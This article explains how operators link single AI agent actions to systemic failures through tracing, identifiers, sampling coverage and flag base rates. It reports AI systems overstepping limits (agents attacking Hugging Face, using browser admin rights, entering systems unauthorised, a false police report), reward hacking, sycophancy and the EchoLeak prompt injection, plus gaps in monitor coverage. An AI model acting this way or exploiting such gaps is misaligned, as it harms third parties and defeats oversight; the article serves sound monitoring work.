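# Linking individual AI actions to systemic failures in production risk monitoring

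## What does it mean to link one AI action to a failure of the whole system?

Production risk monitoring is the practice of watching an AI system after its release for signs that it is doing harm or is about to. Most monitors judge one output at a time, with a classifier or a human reviewer either passing or flagging it. Many serious failures show only across a sequence of steps, over one customer's history, in a whole population of users, or in the exchanges between several AI agents (programs in which a language model picks steps and carries them out with software tools). Linking individual actions to systemic failures means using records of single outputs to work out whether the system as a whole has failed and where the fault lies.

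Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer returns a kettle well within the shop's thirty-day limit, but the agent refuses the refund, and a member of staff notices and pays it. The agent could have made a chance error and would have approved the same request a minute later. Or an update the night before could have swapped the day and month in order dates, so that the agent now misreads many of them. This one refusal would look the same in either case, but the total number of wrong refusals would differ. If the shop decides 200,000 refund requests a month, a chance error in one case out of 2,000 produces 100 wrong refusals, scattered at random, while a date fault that affects 3% of requests produces 6,000.

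Chance is a possible explanation because agents can behave differently each time they attempt the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this as outcome consistency in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They give an agent the same task several times, take the share p of attempts that succeed, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over many tasks. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on a task scores 0.64 on it, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, because the score measures consistency, not correctness. The shop could repeat the kettle request ten times. A mixture of approvals and refusals would point to chance. Ten refusals would point to a fault, but would not show how many other customers it affects.

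An *action* is one output, tool call or message that an AI system produces, such as the refusal or the order lookup before it. A *run* is all the actions that an agent takes on one task, in order. A *session* is one continuous stretch of use by one customer and may include several runs, such as one about the kettle and then one about delivery. An *account* is the identity by which the operator recognises a customer across visits, and it groups that customer's sessions. A *deployment* is a particular version of the system in service, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools and settings. A *monitor* is any rule, classifier, model or person that examines actions, or the stored records of them, after deployment. A *flag* is a monitor's mark that an action or run may be a failure.

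A *systemic failure* is one whose cause or harm lies in the system as a whole rather than in one isolated action. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers that all work as designed, so checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. For example, the shop's database stores dates correctly and its model reads dates correctly, but the two use different orders for day and month. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) holds that integration defects like this one, rather than errors on single tasks, are the main source of failure in most newly launched agent systems.

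### Four forms of systemic failure

The simplest case is one defect repeated across many interactions. Suppose a bank's chat assistant quotes last year's overdraft fee to everyone who asks. A careful reviewer could catch the error in any one answer, but couldn't tell from that answer alone that the others share its cause. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) calls this multiplicity, and notes that when millions of people use a language model every month, even a small probability of a false statement can affect thousands of them.

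Harmless steps can also cause harm in combination. For example, an agent tidying a company's storage might copy a backup into a temporary folder, delete the original as a duplicate, and empty the temporary folder a day later. The company's rules permit every step, but together the steps leave it with no backup. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026), a taxonomy of failures that draws on production systems handling around a billion events a day, classifies this as a cascading decision error, in which each step passes its own validation checks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists some of the ways an agent's plausible outputs turn into a failed run: it trusts stale memory, skips a validation, or asks a human for help too late.

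When many agents act together, the system may fail even though no single agent is at fault. For example, a wholesaler might use one agent to forecast demand and another to buy stock. The buyer orders more garden hoses because the forecast has risen. The forecaster mistakes those purchases for customer orders and raises the forecast again, and within a week the warehouse is full of hoses. Each agent has done its job with the information it had. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes the general mechanism, in which one agent's output becomes another's input and an unchecked error can pass from agent to agent.

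Finally, harm can be spread so thinly that no single case shows it. For example, a job-search assistant might recommend slightly lower-paid jobs to women than to men with the same record. Each job is real and suits the applicant, and the gap appears only in averages over many thousands of people. In the overdraft fee example, by contrast, each customer receives a wrong answer. Paeth and colleagues give a disputed real case, the allegation that YouTube disproportionately recommended election-fraud content to viewers who already doubted the election. They write that it is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, and the case for calling it an incident rests on the effect on society.

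Real failures mix these forms. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* describes an access-decision service that people could reach through a software interface or a web page. The service made different decisions on the same request depending on the route. Each route performed acceptably by itself, and someone found the inconsistency only by comparing the two, which a monitor that checks one decision at a time does not do.

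### Detecting, attributing, deciding

People who say that a company "caught" a failure may mean any of three things. Detection is noticing a pattern, such as a rise in wrong refusals at the shop or a cluster of them in orders from the first days of the month. Attribution is finding the step, component or change that produced the pattern, in this case the swapped dates. Response is deciding what to do, which could mean switching the agent off, paying back everyone it refused, or waiting for more evidence. These tasks need different records and often different people, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint database. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must answer it. Academics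 who analysed the complaints together found problematic trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the database.

The tasks need not come in that order either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to the company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, staff had judged from early usage and user feedback that the behaviour was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version. At the end of that week, OpenAI gave an early assessment that several changes, which had each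 looked beneficial, may have tipped the model into sycophancy when combined. OpenAI could decide what to do before attributing the failure to a cause because it had a sound earlier version to restore.

Dai and colleagues compare this with reports on Reddit, from around the same time, of people who had developed "spiritual delusions" over long use of ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them, and rolling it back was not a ready fix. People had noticed a pattern, but nobody had identified its cause, and it was far from clear what the company should do.

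### Why testing before release cannot replace monitoring

OpenAI tested the April update before launching it. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the favourable results. The company has since promised to add a test for sycophancy, but that test won't address other behaviours that nobody has anticipated.

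Scale is a harder obstacle, because no test suite comes near the volume of real use. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 replies. A test of 10,000 replies would have about a 90% chance of finding none, while a service that sends 50 million replies a day would produce about 500. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses this problem. Its method extrapolates from the test queries most likely to draw out a bad answer, and can predict whether such behaviour will emerge at up to a thousand times the tested volume. The method helps with behaviours that somebody already knows to look for.

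Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI try to close the gap more directly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then counts the misbehaviour. When the real rate of a behaviour later changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. Predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but one was far too low. For what the team calls calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training reward, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

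Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and think better engineering could remove many of them. Even if it did, two limits would remain. First, their graders judged only the final reply in each conversation, so a perfect simulation graded this way would still miss harm that builds up over a run or across users. Second, the method depends on monitoring, both for the recent production traffic it starts from and for the measurements the team repeats after release to check the forecast. A forecast made on release day would also miss later changes in misbehaviour rates, which often varied more within one deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system's instructions make that comparison less certain.

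*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that testing multi-agent systems is necessary but not sufficient, because some joint behaviour appears only at the scale and diversity of production.

### What NIST found about the state of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, divides monitoring into six categories, based on three online workshops and a literature review. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held the workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 specialists from federal agencies at one, 26 from universities, civil society and industry at another, and 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium at the third. (These figures add up to 216, although the report elsewhere gives the total as more than 250.) The team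 expanded the literature review from 23 papers to 87, including work that described real monitoring or advanced the methods for it. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements and excerpts from the papers by theme to produce the categories. The right-hand column below applies each category to the refund agent.

| Category | Question it asks | At the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do decisions match the refund policy? |
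| Operational | Does the infrastructure give steady service? | Is the order database reachable and fast? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do customers understand why the agent refused? |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Can someone talk the agent into a refund nobody owes? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and directives? | Do refusals respect consumer law? |
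| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do some groups of customers lose out more than others? |

The categories divide monitoring by what it measures rather than by whether it covers single actions or the whole system. An operator could do the monitoring in most of them one action at a time. The swapped dates would be noticed, under functionality or compliance, only if someone compared the refusals.

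In the last category, the only one with scale in its name, Rao and colleagues report that the schemes organisations use to log individual incidents do not capture large-scale impacts. This finding is based on what practitioners and the literature say. NIST did not test it by planting a widespread harm and checking whether an incident log revealed it. The support in the literature comes mainly from Dai and colleagues and from Paeth and colleagues, who edit the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI.

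The finding is plausible given how such catalogues are compiled. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) counted 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025, drawn from 4,743 reports. Each entry is a collection of media reports about the same event, so a harm is included only if it can be tied to an event that journalists covered. Harms that stretch over time also fit badly. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped to brand families as fraudsters. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty component entered the process or when the damage to the families ended, and editors must choose between one entry for the whole affair and one for every family.

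A refused refund on a kettle will never appear in a catalogue of that kind. If any record of it exists, it will be in the operator's own logs, and Rao and colleagues list logs fragmented across distributed infrastructure as one of the barriers to monitoring.

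## What must be recorded so that separate actions can be joined?

An operator needs a *trace* to tell whether one wrong refusal belongs to a pattern. A trace is the stored record of a run, with identifiers that show which step led to which. Suppose the shop's refund agent now has a *subagent*, a second agent that handles part of a task, work out the age of each order. The shop is halfway through an update, so some copies of this order checker run version 2.0 and others run version 2.1. Two customers ask for refunds in the same second, one for a kettle and one for a toaster, and the shop stores six records.

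| Step | Time | Run | Parent step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:04:01 | Kettle | none | Refund agent | Asks for the age of the order |
| 2 | 10:04:01 | Toaster | none | Refund agent | Asks for the age of the order |
| 3 | 10:04:03 | Check 53 | *missing* | Order checker 2.0 | Answers "over 30 days" |
| 4 | 10:04:03 | Check 54 | *missing* | Order checker 2.1 | Answers "over 30 days" |
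| 5 | 10:04:05 | Kettle | 1 | Refund agent | Refuses the refund |
| 6 | 10:04:05 | Toaster | 2 | Refund agent | Refuses the refund |

The toaster really was too old, but the kettle had arrived twelve days earlier. One of the order checkers gave a wrong answer, and nobody can tell which, because steps 3 and 4 lack the identifier of the step that called them. The times don't help, since the requests went out together and the answers came back together. If step 4 had step 1 recorded as its parent, the shop would know that version 2.1 gave the wrong answer about the kettle.

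The gap becomes more serious over a month, because the shop can count its wrong refusals but not by version. Staff who handle complaints mark refusals as wrong on steps like 5, while the version number is recorded on steps like 3 and 4.

### Distributed tracing

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. One click on a shopping site can set off work in dozens of programs on different machines, each with its own log. Distributed tracing joins those logs. Each operation produces a *span*, a record with a start time, an end time and identifiers for the whole trace, the span itself and the parent span that called it, if there is one. When one program calls another, it sends the trace identifier and its own span identifier with the request. The second program records these in its own span as the trace and parent identifiers. Engineers can then gather the spans that share a trace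 identifier and use the parent identifiers to arrange them as a tree.

If one program fails to pass the identifiers on, the next one starts a new trace and the tree splits into two unconnected pieces, as happened with the order checker. Rao and colleagues add a difficulty from the literature on agents. Messages take time to travel, so nobody can record the state of every agent in a large system at the same instant. Parent identifiers avoid part of this problem because they show that one step led to another without anyone having to compare two machines' clocks.

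OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets a common format for traces. It also publishes semantic conventions, which are lists of agreed names for what programs record. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model that the program requested and the model that replied. The requested model and the one that replied can differ, as in the example values, where a program requests "gpt-4" and gets its answer from "gpt-4-0613". An operator that stored only the requested name could therefore miss a change from one dated version to the next.

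These names are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so anyone searching old and new records together has to look under both names. According to TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, release 1.42.0 moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository, where they are still labeled "Development". OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now only directs readers there. TrueFoundry also points out that two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry data and disagree about what a model call means.

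*Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal from the developers of the open-source website software Drupal, describes how nonstandard fields make records harder to join. Drupal's parent and subagent calls already share an identifier, but the software stores it in tags with undocumented prefixes that nobody owns. Every dashboard or debugger has to decode the prefixes and rebuild the grouping, and one recent change introduced a prefix that no existing tool could read. The developers want to use OpenTelemetry's conversation field instead, so that any tool that follows the conventions could group the calls. A shared conversation identifier still cannot show which call led to which. Operators can also translate nonconforming records afterwards. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, documents how to do this and notes that Anthropic's coding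 agent Claude Code already fills in many of the standard fields.

A simple system needs to record less. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies three agents that answer research questions: an orchestrator that chooses the next move, a search agent and an execution agent. Each event is recorded with a run identifier, a time, an event type, the agent's role and details of the event. The team also stores the model settings and a fingerprint of the source code. In one failed run, the orchestrator repeated a search about a poem by Audre Lorde and kept reopening the same web pages. Each call returned a success status, so the loop was visible only in the sequence of calls. The team lists no parent-step field, but with only one search agent and one execution agent, role and order are probably enough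 to match a request to its answer. If two search agents worked at once, the system would have the same problem as the shop.

### The link that each field carries

The parent step is one of ten kinds of record an operator needs to trace a single action to a fault in the system.

| Record | Link lost without it |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | From an action to the rest of the same task |
| Parent-step identifier | From an answer to the request behind it |
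| Time | From the first failures to whatever changed just before them |
| Account | From one visit to the same customer's other visits |
| Agent and subagent identity | From an action to the particular copy that took it |
| Model version | From a rise in failures to a model update |
| System prompt version | From a rise in failures to a change in the standing instructions |
| Tool call, arguments and result | From a decision to the information it rested on |
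| Permissions | From an action to the person or rule that allowed it |
| Outside evidence, such as network logs | From the agent's own record to what happened elsewhere |

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a similar list in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*: activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. They chose these records by asking what an investigator would need to test each possible cause of an incident. They divide the causes into system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as a broken tool or a misleading web page; and cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks or misjudges something it was given. They borrow from accident investigation in fields like aviation, but have not run a trial to see whether investigators who have these records find more causes.

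Ezell and colleagues examine a real case, EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. From public information, they cannot tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The two explanations need different fixes. To tell which is right, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning trace (the text in which it works through a task). Even then, the trace might not settle the question, because it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

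The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, is easy to leave out of a log because it is the same in every conversation. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A log that recorded only the model's version would not show this change. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep change logs that cover the surrounding code as well as the training. OpenTelemetry has an optional field for the full text of the instructions and another for the agent's version, which an operator could update each time the prompt is edited.

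Tool records can reveal that a failure was caused by the model's surroundings rather than the model itself. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer support agent that looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. The lookup service limits how often the agent may call it, and when the agent hits the limit, it gives generic advice. Anyone reading only the answers would think the model was sometimes careless. If the result of each lookup is recorded with the answer, a reader can see that the bad answers followed failed lookups. Ezell and colleagues would also record the state of the tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

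On permissions, Ezell and colleagues ask whether the agent got into each tool with the user's credentials, with the developer's, through an account it created, or without needing credentials. A tool call that deletes a folder looks the same whether the customer granted that permission or an administrator left it on by mistake. Fixing the administrator's mistake means checking every other agent with the same setting. OpenTelemetry's field lists for calling an agent and running a tool have no entry for permissions or the customer's account, so an operator has to add both.

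Outside evidence matters because an agent's trace holds only what the software around the agent captures. Ezell and colleagues describe a browser agent whose log consists of screenshots, which may not show that someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Network logs come from separate equipment and can list connections that the trace omits. According to Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology news site, OpenAI compares the two for sensitive workloads. This comparison is reportedly the last of four layers in a detection system that the company expanded after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

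### Identifiers for agents

Accounts and access keys do not identify agents well. One customer's account can cover many agents. An API token, the key a program presents to an online service, usually identifies a user or a device, and the next service cannot interpret it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose an ID for each *instance*, which is roughly one user's chat session with one system. The ID would consist of a unique string and a set of attributes, such as the system's test results, its earlier incidents or the name of the company running it.

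The attributes could also record which instance created which. In a hypothetical example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an assistant to run a personalised influence campaign, and the assistant creates a separate instance for each target. Any one of these instances might appear to be having an ordinary conversation. If its ID links to the instance that created it, an investigator can follow that link and look for the others.

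An ID is useful only if other people can trust it. Someone could alter it in transit, forge one in another company's name or attach a genuine ID to the wrong instance. Chan and colleagues think existing techniques (encrypted connections, digital signatures and standards for binding a label to a piece of content) could help with all three problems. They recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact real people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. Two years later, Rao and colleagues reported that agent identifiers were still neither standardised nor mature.

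Subagents are harder to track. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that an agent can call copies of itself, or train or program another agent, and that no method existed for determining when it had done so. A parent-step field is therefore reliable only when the software that starts the subagent fills it in. Chan and colleagues also note that the company running an agent can generally see all of the agent's outputs, while the provider of a tool sees only what concerns its own service. A flight-booking site, for example, can log the booking but not the email that prompted it.

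### Coverage

Complete records are of little use if nobody examines them. Coverage, the share of traffic that a monitor examines, can be very low. Anthropic uses automated monitors to review transcripts of its internal AI use after the fact. According to Diario TI's account of the company's August 2026 risk report, the monitors examined only a 0.2% sample of part of this traffic. Diario TI also reports that this part included the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models got into real systems without authorisation.

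If a monitor samples a share s of runs at random, the chance that it examines at least one of n independent incidents is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With s at 0.002, the chance is about 2% for ten incidents and 18% for a hundred, and reaching 95% takes about 1,500. These figures assume that the monitor detects every incident it examines. If it detects only half, reaching 95% takes about 3,000. Incidents that occur together are harder to find, because ten in a single run count as one draw, with a 0.2% chance.

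A sample this small can still measure a common fault. A 0.2% sample of the shop's monthly refund requests would contain 400 requests. The date fault affects 3% of requests, so the sample would include about 12 wrong refusals, enough for a reviewer to notice. An error that affects one request in 2,000 would most likely not appear in the sample.

Sampling can also break the links between actions. If the shop sampled single actions at random, the chance of keeping both a particular request and the subagent's answer would be 0.002 × 0.002, or four in a million. Sampling whole traces at the same rate would keep two in a thousand, with every link intact. Under OpenTelemetry, software should supply a few fields when a span begins, including the type of operation and the requested model, so that a sampler can use them. A sampler that decides at that point cannot favour runs that end badly, because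 their outcome isn't known yet. Deciding after the run ends solves this, but the operator must hold every trace until then.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They reportedly found that between May and July the system may have failed to review about 10% of the traffic it should have monitored from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the faults they found.

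If the unmonitored traffic is random, 90% coverage is far better than 0.2%, because ten independent incidents would almost never all fall into the missing 10%. But a gap caused by a fault in the monitoring is unlikely to be random. It may include all the traffic of one kind, and then the monitoring would miss every incident of that kind, however many there were. Diario TI reports one such gap at Anthropic, where a METR researcher found in March that an error had left calls to subagents unreviewed. The company corrected it within a day. An average over all traffic can hide such a gap, so an operator has to calculate coverage separately for each *slice*, a subset of traffic that shares a property such as a tool, a model version or a type of agent.

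Outsiders have little to check these numbers against. Anthropic says that most of its high-risk internal use takes place where it has monitoring, but it publishes no percentages, and both companies could remove what they considered confidential from METR's reviews before publication. The numbers also leave out some use. Rao and colleagues describe employees who have approved AI tools at work but ask AI services certain questions through personal accounts, where the employer has no log to sample.

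### Privacy and retention

The fields that explain the most are often the ones with the strongest reasons to leave out. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends not recording instructions, messages or outputs unless the operator chooses to, because they are sensitive and often large. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. With the default settings, the shop would know when its agent called the order database and how long the call took, but it would not have the returned date, which would show that the day and month were swapped.

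OpenTelemetry suggests that live services store the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and put a reference to it in the trace. An engineer could then follow a run step by step without reading what the customer wrote, and ask for access to a single message if needed. In the April 2026 version, a common format for these references was still on the project's to-do list. Each operator has to invent its own, with the same risk of unreadable identifiers that the Drupal developers describe.

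Joined records raise privacy problems even when names are removed. Ezell and colleagues recommend anonymised identifiers for users and sessions, which let an operator connect a customer's third refusal with the first two without knowing who the customer is. But Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of activity can identify a person even when the identifier reveals nothing. A longer joined history contains more of this information. Techniques that group similar conversations and show analysts only summaries reduce the exposure but lose detail. Activity logs may also contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent.

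Time limits on retention can also prevent joins. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its usage policies. This sensibly limits what the company holds, but it makes a record's retention depend on an earlier flag. If a harmful sequence stretches over three months and only the last step triggers a flag, the harmless-looking steps that led up to it may already have been deleted.

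Detection can take longer than 30 days. Diario TI, citing *The Hacker News*, reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 and that the company discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The model was running in an evaluation or in internal use, so the limits for customer data may not have applied. If a 30-day limit had applied, the record would have expired about six weeks before the discovery.

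Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation needs more time. The default would be longer for agents that handle financial decisions or have access to people's accounts. An operator could also delete content early but keep the identifiers, times and version numbers. The shop could then still count wrong refusals by version after deleting customers' messages, but it could no longer read the dates those refusals relied on. Some customers have agreements under which the AI company stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible in those cases, and suggest strict limits on who qualifies.

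## What can a monitor conclude from one flagged action?

Suppose the shop has kept every record it needs, and a monitor flags the refused refund on the kettle. The flag might come from a pattern in the model's internal activity, the wording of the refusal, another model's reading of the run, an error from the order database or an angry reply from the customer. These signals provide different evidence, but whichever one the monitor uses, most flags will be false alarms if true failures are rare enough, even if the monitor seldom makes a mistake.

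### Signals from a single action

A language model computes lists of numbers called activations as it processes text. An activation probe is a small classifier that engineers train to recognise a pattern in those numbers, usually from examples of harmful and harmless behaviour. Because the model already computes the activations, engineers can run a probe on every action with little extra computation. A high score means that the activations resemble those from the harmful examples. An engineer can't tell from the score alone what the model did or whether anybody had authorised it.

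*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind that run a probe first and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's system looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and examines both the user's message and the reply. Google DeepMind's system looks for help with cyberattacks and examines only the user's message. In Google DeepMind's tests, known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method. Both companies built these systems to find people misusing a model. Such misuse is easier to detect than a model departing from its instructions, because examples of misuse are easier to collect. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is still evaluating whether its own probes detect new forms of misbehaviour.

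A text classifier assigns a model's inputs or outputs to categories, such as threats or malware. It would not help in the kettle case, because "Your order is outside the thirty-day limit" is a polite, ordinary sentence whether or not it is true.

Classifiers have a different problem when an agent's assigned task requires dangerous text. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the classifiers that protect its public services would have flagged the test's high-risk outputs as unsafe. But an agent that attacks only its assigned target also writes such outputs, and OpenAI runs these tests without the classifiers that would block them. A classifier that reads a single output probably could not distinguish an attack on the practice target from an attack on Hugging Face. Context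 from outside that output can help. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI improved its safeguards' handling of context from several conversations for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released that September.

A reviewing model has more evidence, because it can read the conversation, the tool calls and their results, and the agent's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) compares two monitors on programming tasks, one that saw only the agent's actions and one that also saw its chain of thought. The monitor with the chain of thought caught far more cheating and missed almost nothing that the other caught. Agents often wrote down what they were about to do, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". A sentence announcing a planted bug is much easier to notice than the bug itself in 10,000 lines of new code.

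A stated plan is good evidence of what an agent was trying to do, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of innocence, because an agent can act without writing down its reasons. A reviewer can also share the agent's mistake. Suppose the kettle arrived on 3 October and the customer asks for a refund on 15 October. The database returns "03/10", which the agent reads as 10 March, so it refuses the refund. A reviewing model that also puts the month first will find the reasoning sound and the refusal correct.

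Permission errors are simpler. When an agent requests something outside its access rights, the system refuses and logs the attempt. From the log, a monitor can be nearly certain what the agent tried to do, but cannot tell why. The agent may have been exploring areas it had no reason to access, or an administrator may have removed a permission that the task required.

The two explanations can both be true. OpenAI's technical report found that agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. In one training task, an agent had to publish a social media post showing a particular time, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser had full administrator rights and used them to change the time. A log of permission errors might contain none of the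 steps that mattered, because the browser already had the rights.

An operator can also check such steps before they happen. Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews any tool call that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each examined run from the Hugging Face incident.

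Users sometimes notice failures that no monitor could have recognised at the time. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. The request could have meant clearing some cells or removing whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, and the mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained.

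Most users do not file a complaint, so Sheahan looked for indirect ones. Reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood had worsened, then judged whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. A worsened mood can therefore help a monitor choose which conversations to read first, but it is weak evidence that any one of them contains a violation. If 1% of conversations contained a violation, only about 2% of those in which the user's mood worsened would contain one.

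A user's annoyance may also point to the wrong fault. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user was frustrated that prompts from ChatGPT had failed to get past a content filter. The reviewing model also flagged ChatGPT's false guarantee that the prompts would work. Another user wanted help making a girl cry and grew anxious about whether she would reply. The girl, who was most at risk from the advice, was not in the conversation to complain. Users seemed unable to notice some of the failures at all. The kettle's owner will probably complain, but a customer who has forgotten when a parcel arrived may accept a wrong refusal.

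### How often a flag is right

If 10 of a million actions are true failures, a monitor with a 90% detection rate flags 9 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless actions. About 0.9% of its flags, or 9 of roughly 1,009, are therefore real failures.

In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are real is

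bd ÷ (bd + (1 − b)f).

The monitor in this example is a good one. Before it runs, any given action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a failure. A flag makes that chance nearly 900 times higher, but it is still only about 1 in 112 because it started so low. Without a flag, the chance is about 1 in a million.

Improving the detection rate hardly changes this. A monitor that caught all 10 failures would produce 1,010 flags, of which 1% would be real. Cutting the false positive rate to 1 in 100,000 instead would leave 9 real flags and 10 false ones. An operator who wants to trust the flags should therefore reduce false alarms first, although this would not catch the failure the monitor missed.

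The base rate of errors matters just as much, and it depends on the state of the whole system. Suppose the shop runs the same monitor on its 200,000 monthly refund requests. In a month with only chance errors, one request in 2,000 ends in a wrong refusal. The monitor flags 90 of these 100 refusals and about 200 correct decisions, so 31% of its flags point to real errors. In a month when the swapped dates affect 3% of requests, it flags 5,400 wrong refusals and 194 correct decisions, so 97% of its flags point to real errors. The flag on the kettle looks the same in either month, and how much the shop should trust it depends on how many other customers have the same problem, which is what the shop wants to find out.

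These calculations assume that the monitor detects every kind of failure equally well. The reviewing model that puts the month first would catch many chance errors but none of the date errors. The number of flags would therefore barely rise in the bad month, and the shop could wrongly conclude that little had gone wrong.

Test results can mislead in a similar way. If half the cases in a test are failures, 99.9% of this monitor's flags will be correct, compared with 0.9% in the million actions above. Sheahan tested reviewing models on a mixture of real traffic and examples from human testers, and problematic behaviour was more common in this mixture than in ordinary traffic. The models' scores combined the share of flags that were right with the share of failures found. GPT-5 beat the older o3, which beat the still older o1. Each model faced the same cases, so the test was a reasonable way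 to rank them, but it could not show what share of their flags would be right in ordinary use.

### What to do with a flag

Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,009 flags would take about 168 hours and find nine failures, while ignoring the flags would miss all nine. So it makes sense to use a flag to decide where to look next.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes a monitor that checks whether an agent has followed the user's instructions when a mistake could do serious harm, such as when it deletes files or transfers sensitive data. According to the guide, a flag means that somebody should review the agent's actions, but it does not establish that the agent disobeyed or that the user broke a rule. OpenAI also warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

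An alert gives the developer identifiers for the request and the response, and sometimes a category of concern, but no transcript. The developer must use the identifiers to find the work in the application's own records. Without those records, the developer would know that something might be wrong but could not find out what. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* suggests that users compare the findings with what they meant the agent to do, and leave the task stopped if they cannot decide.

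Pausing an agent to investigate a flag can make sense even when the flag is probably wrong. With 9 real flags in 1,009, pausing on every flag is worthwhile if a pause prevents the failure and the failure would do more than about 112 times as much harm as a pause. That may well be true for an agent about to delete a customer's only backup, but not for one about to refuse a refund on a kettle. A pause can also come too late, because OpenAI's monitor runs alongside the agent. An action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation does not undo it.

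### OpenAI's four layers

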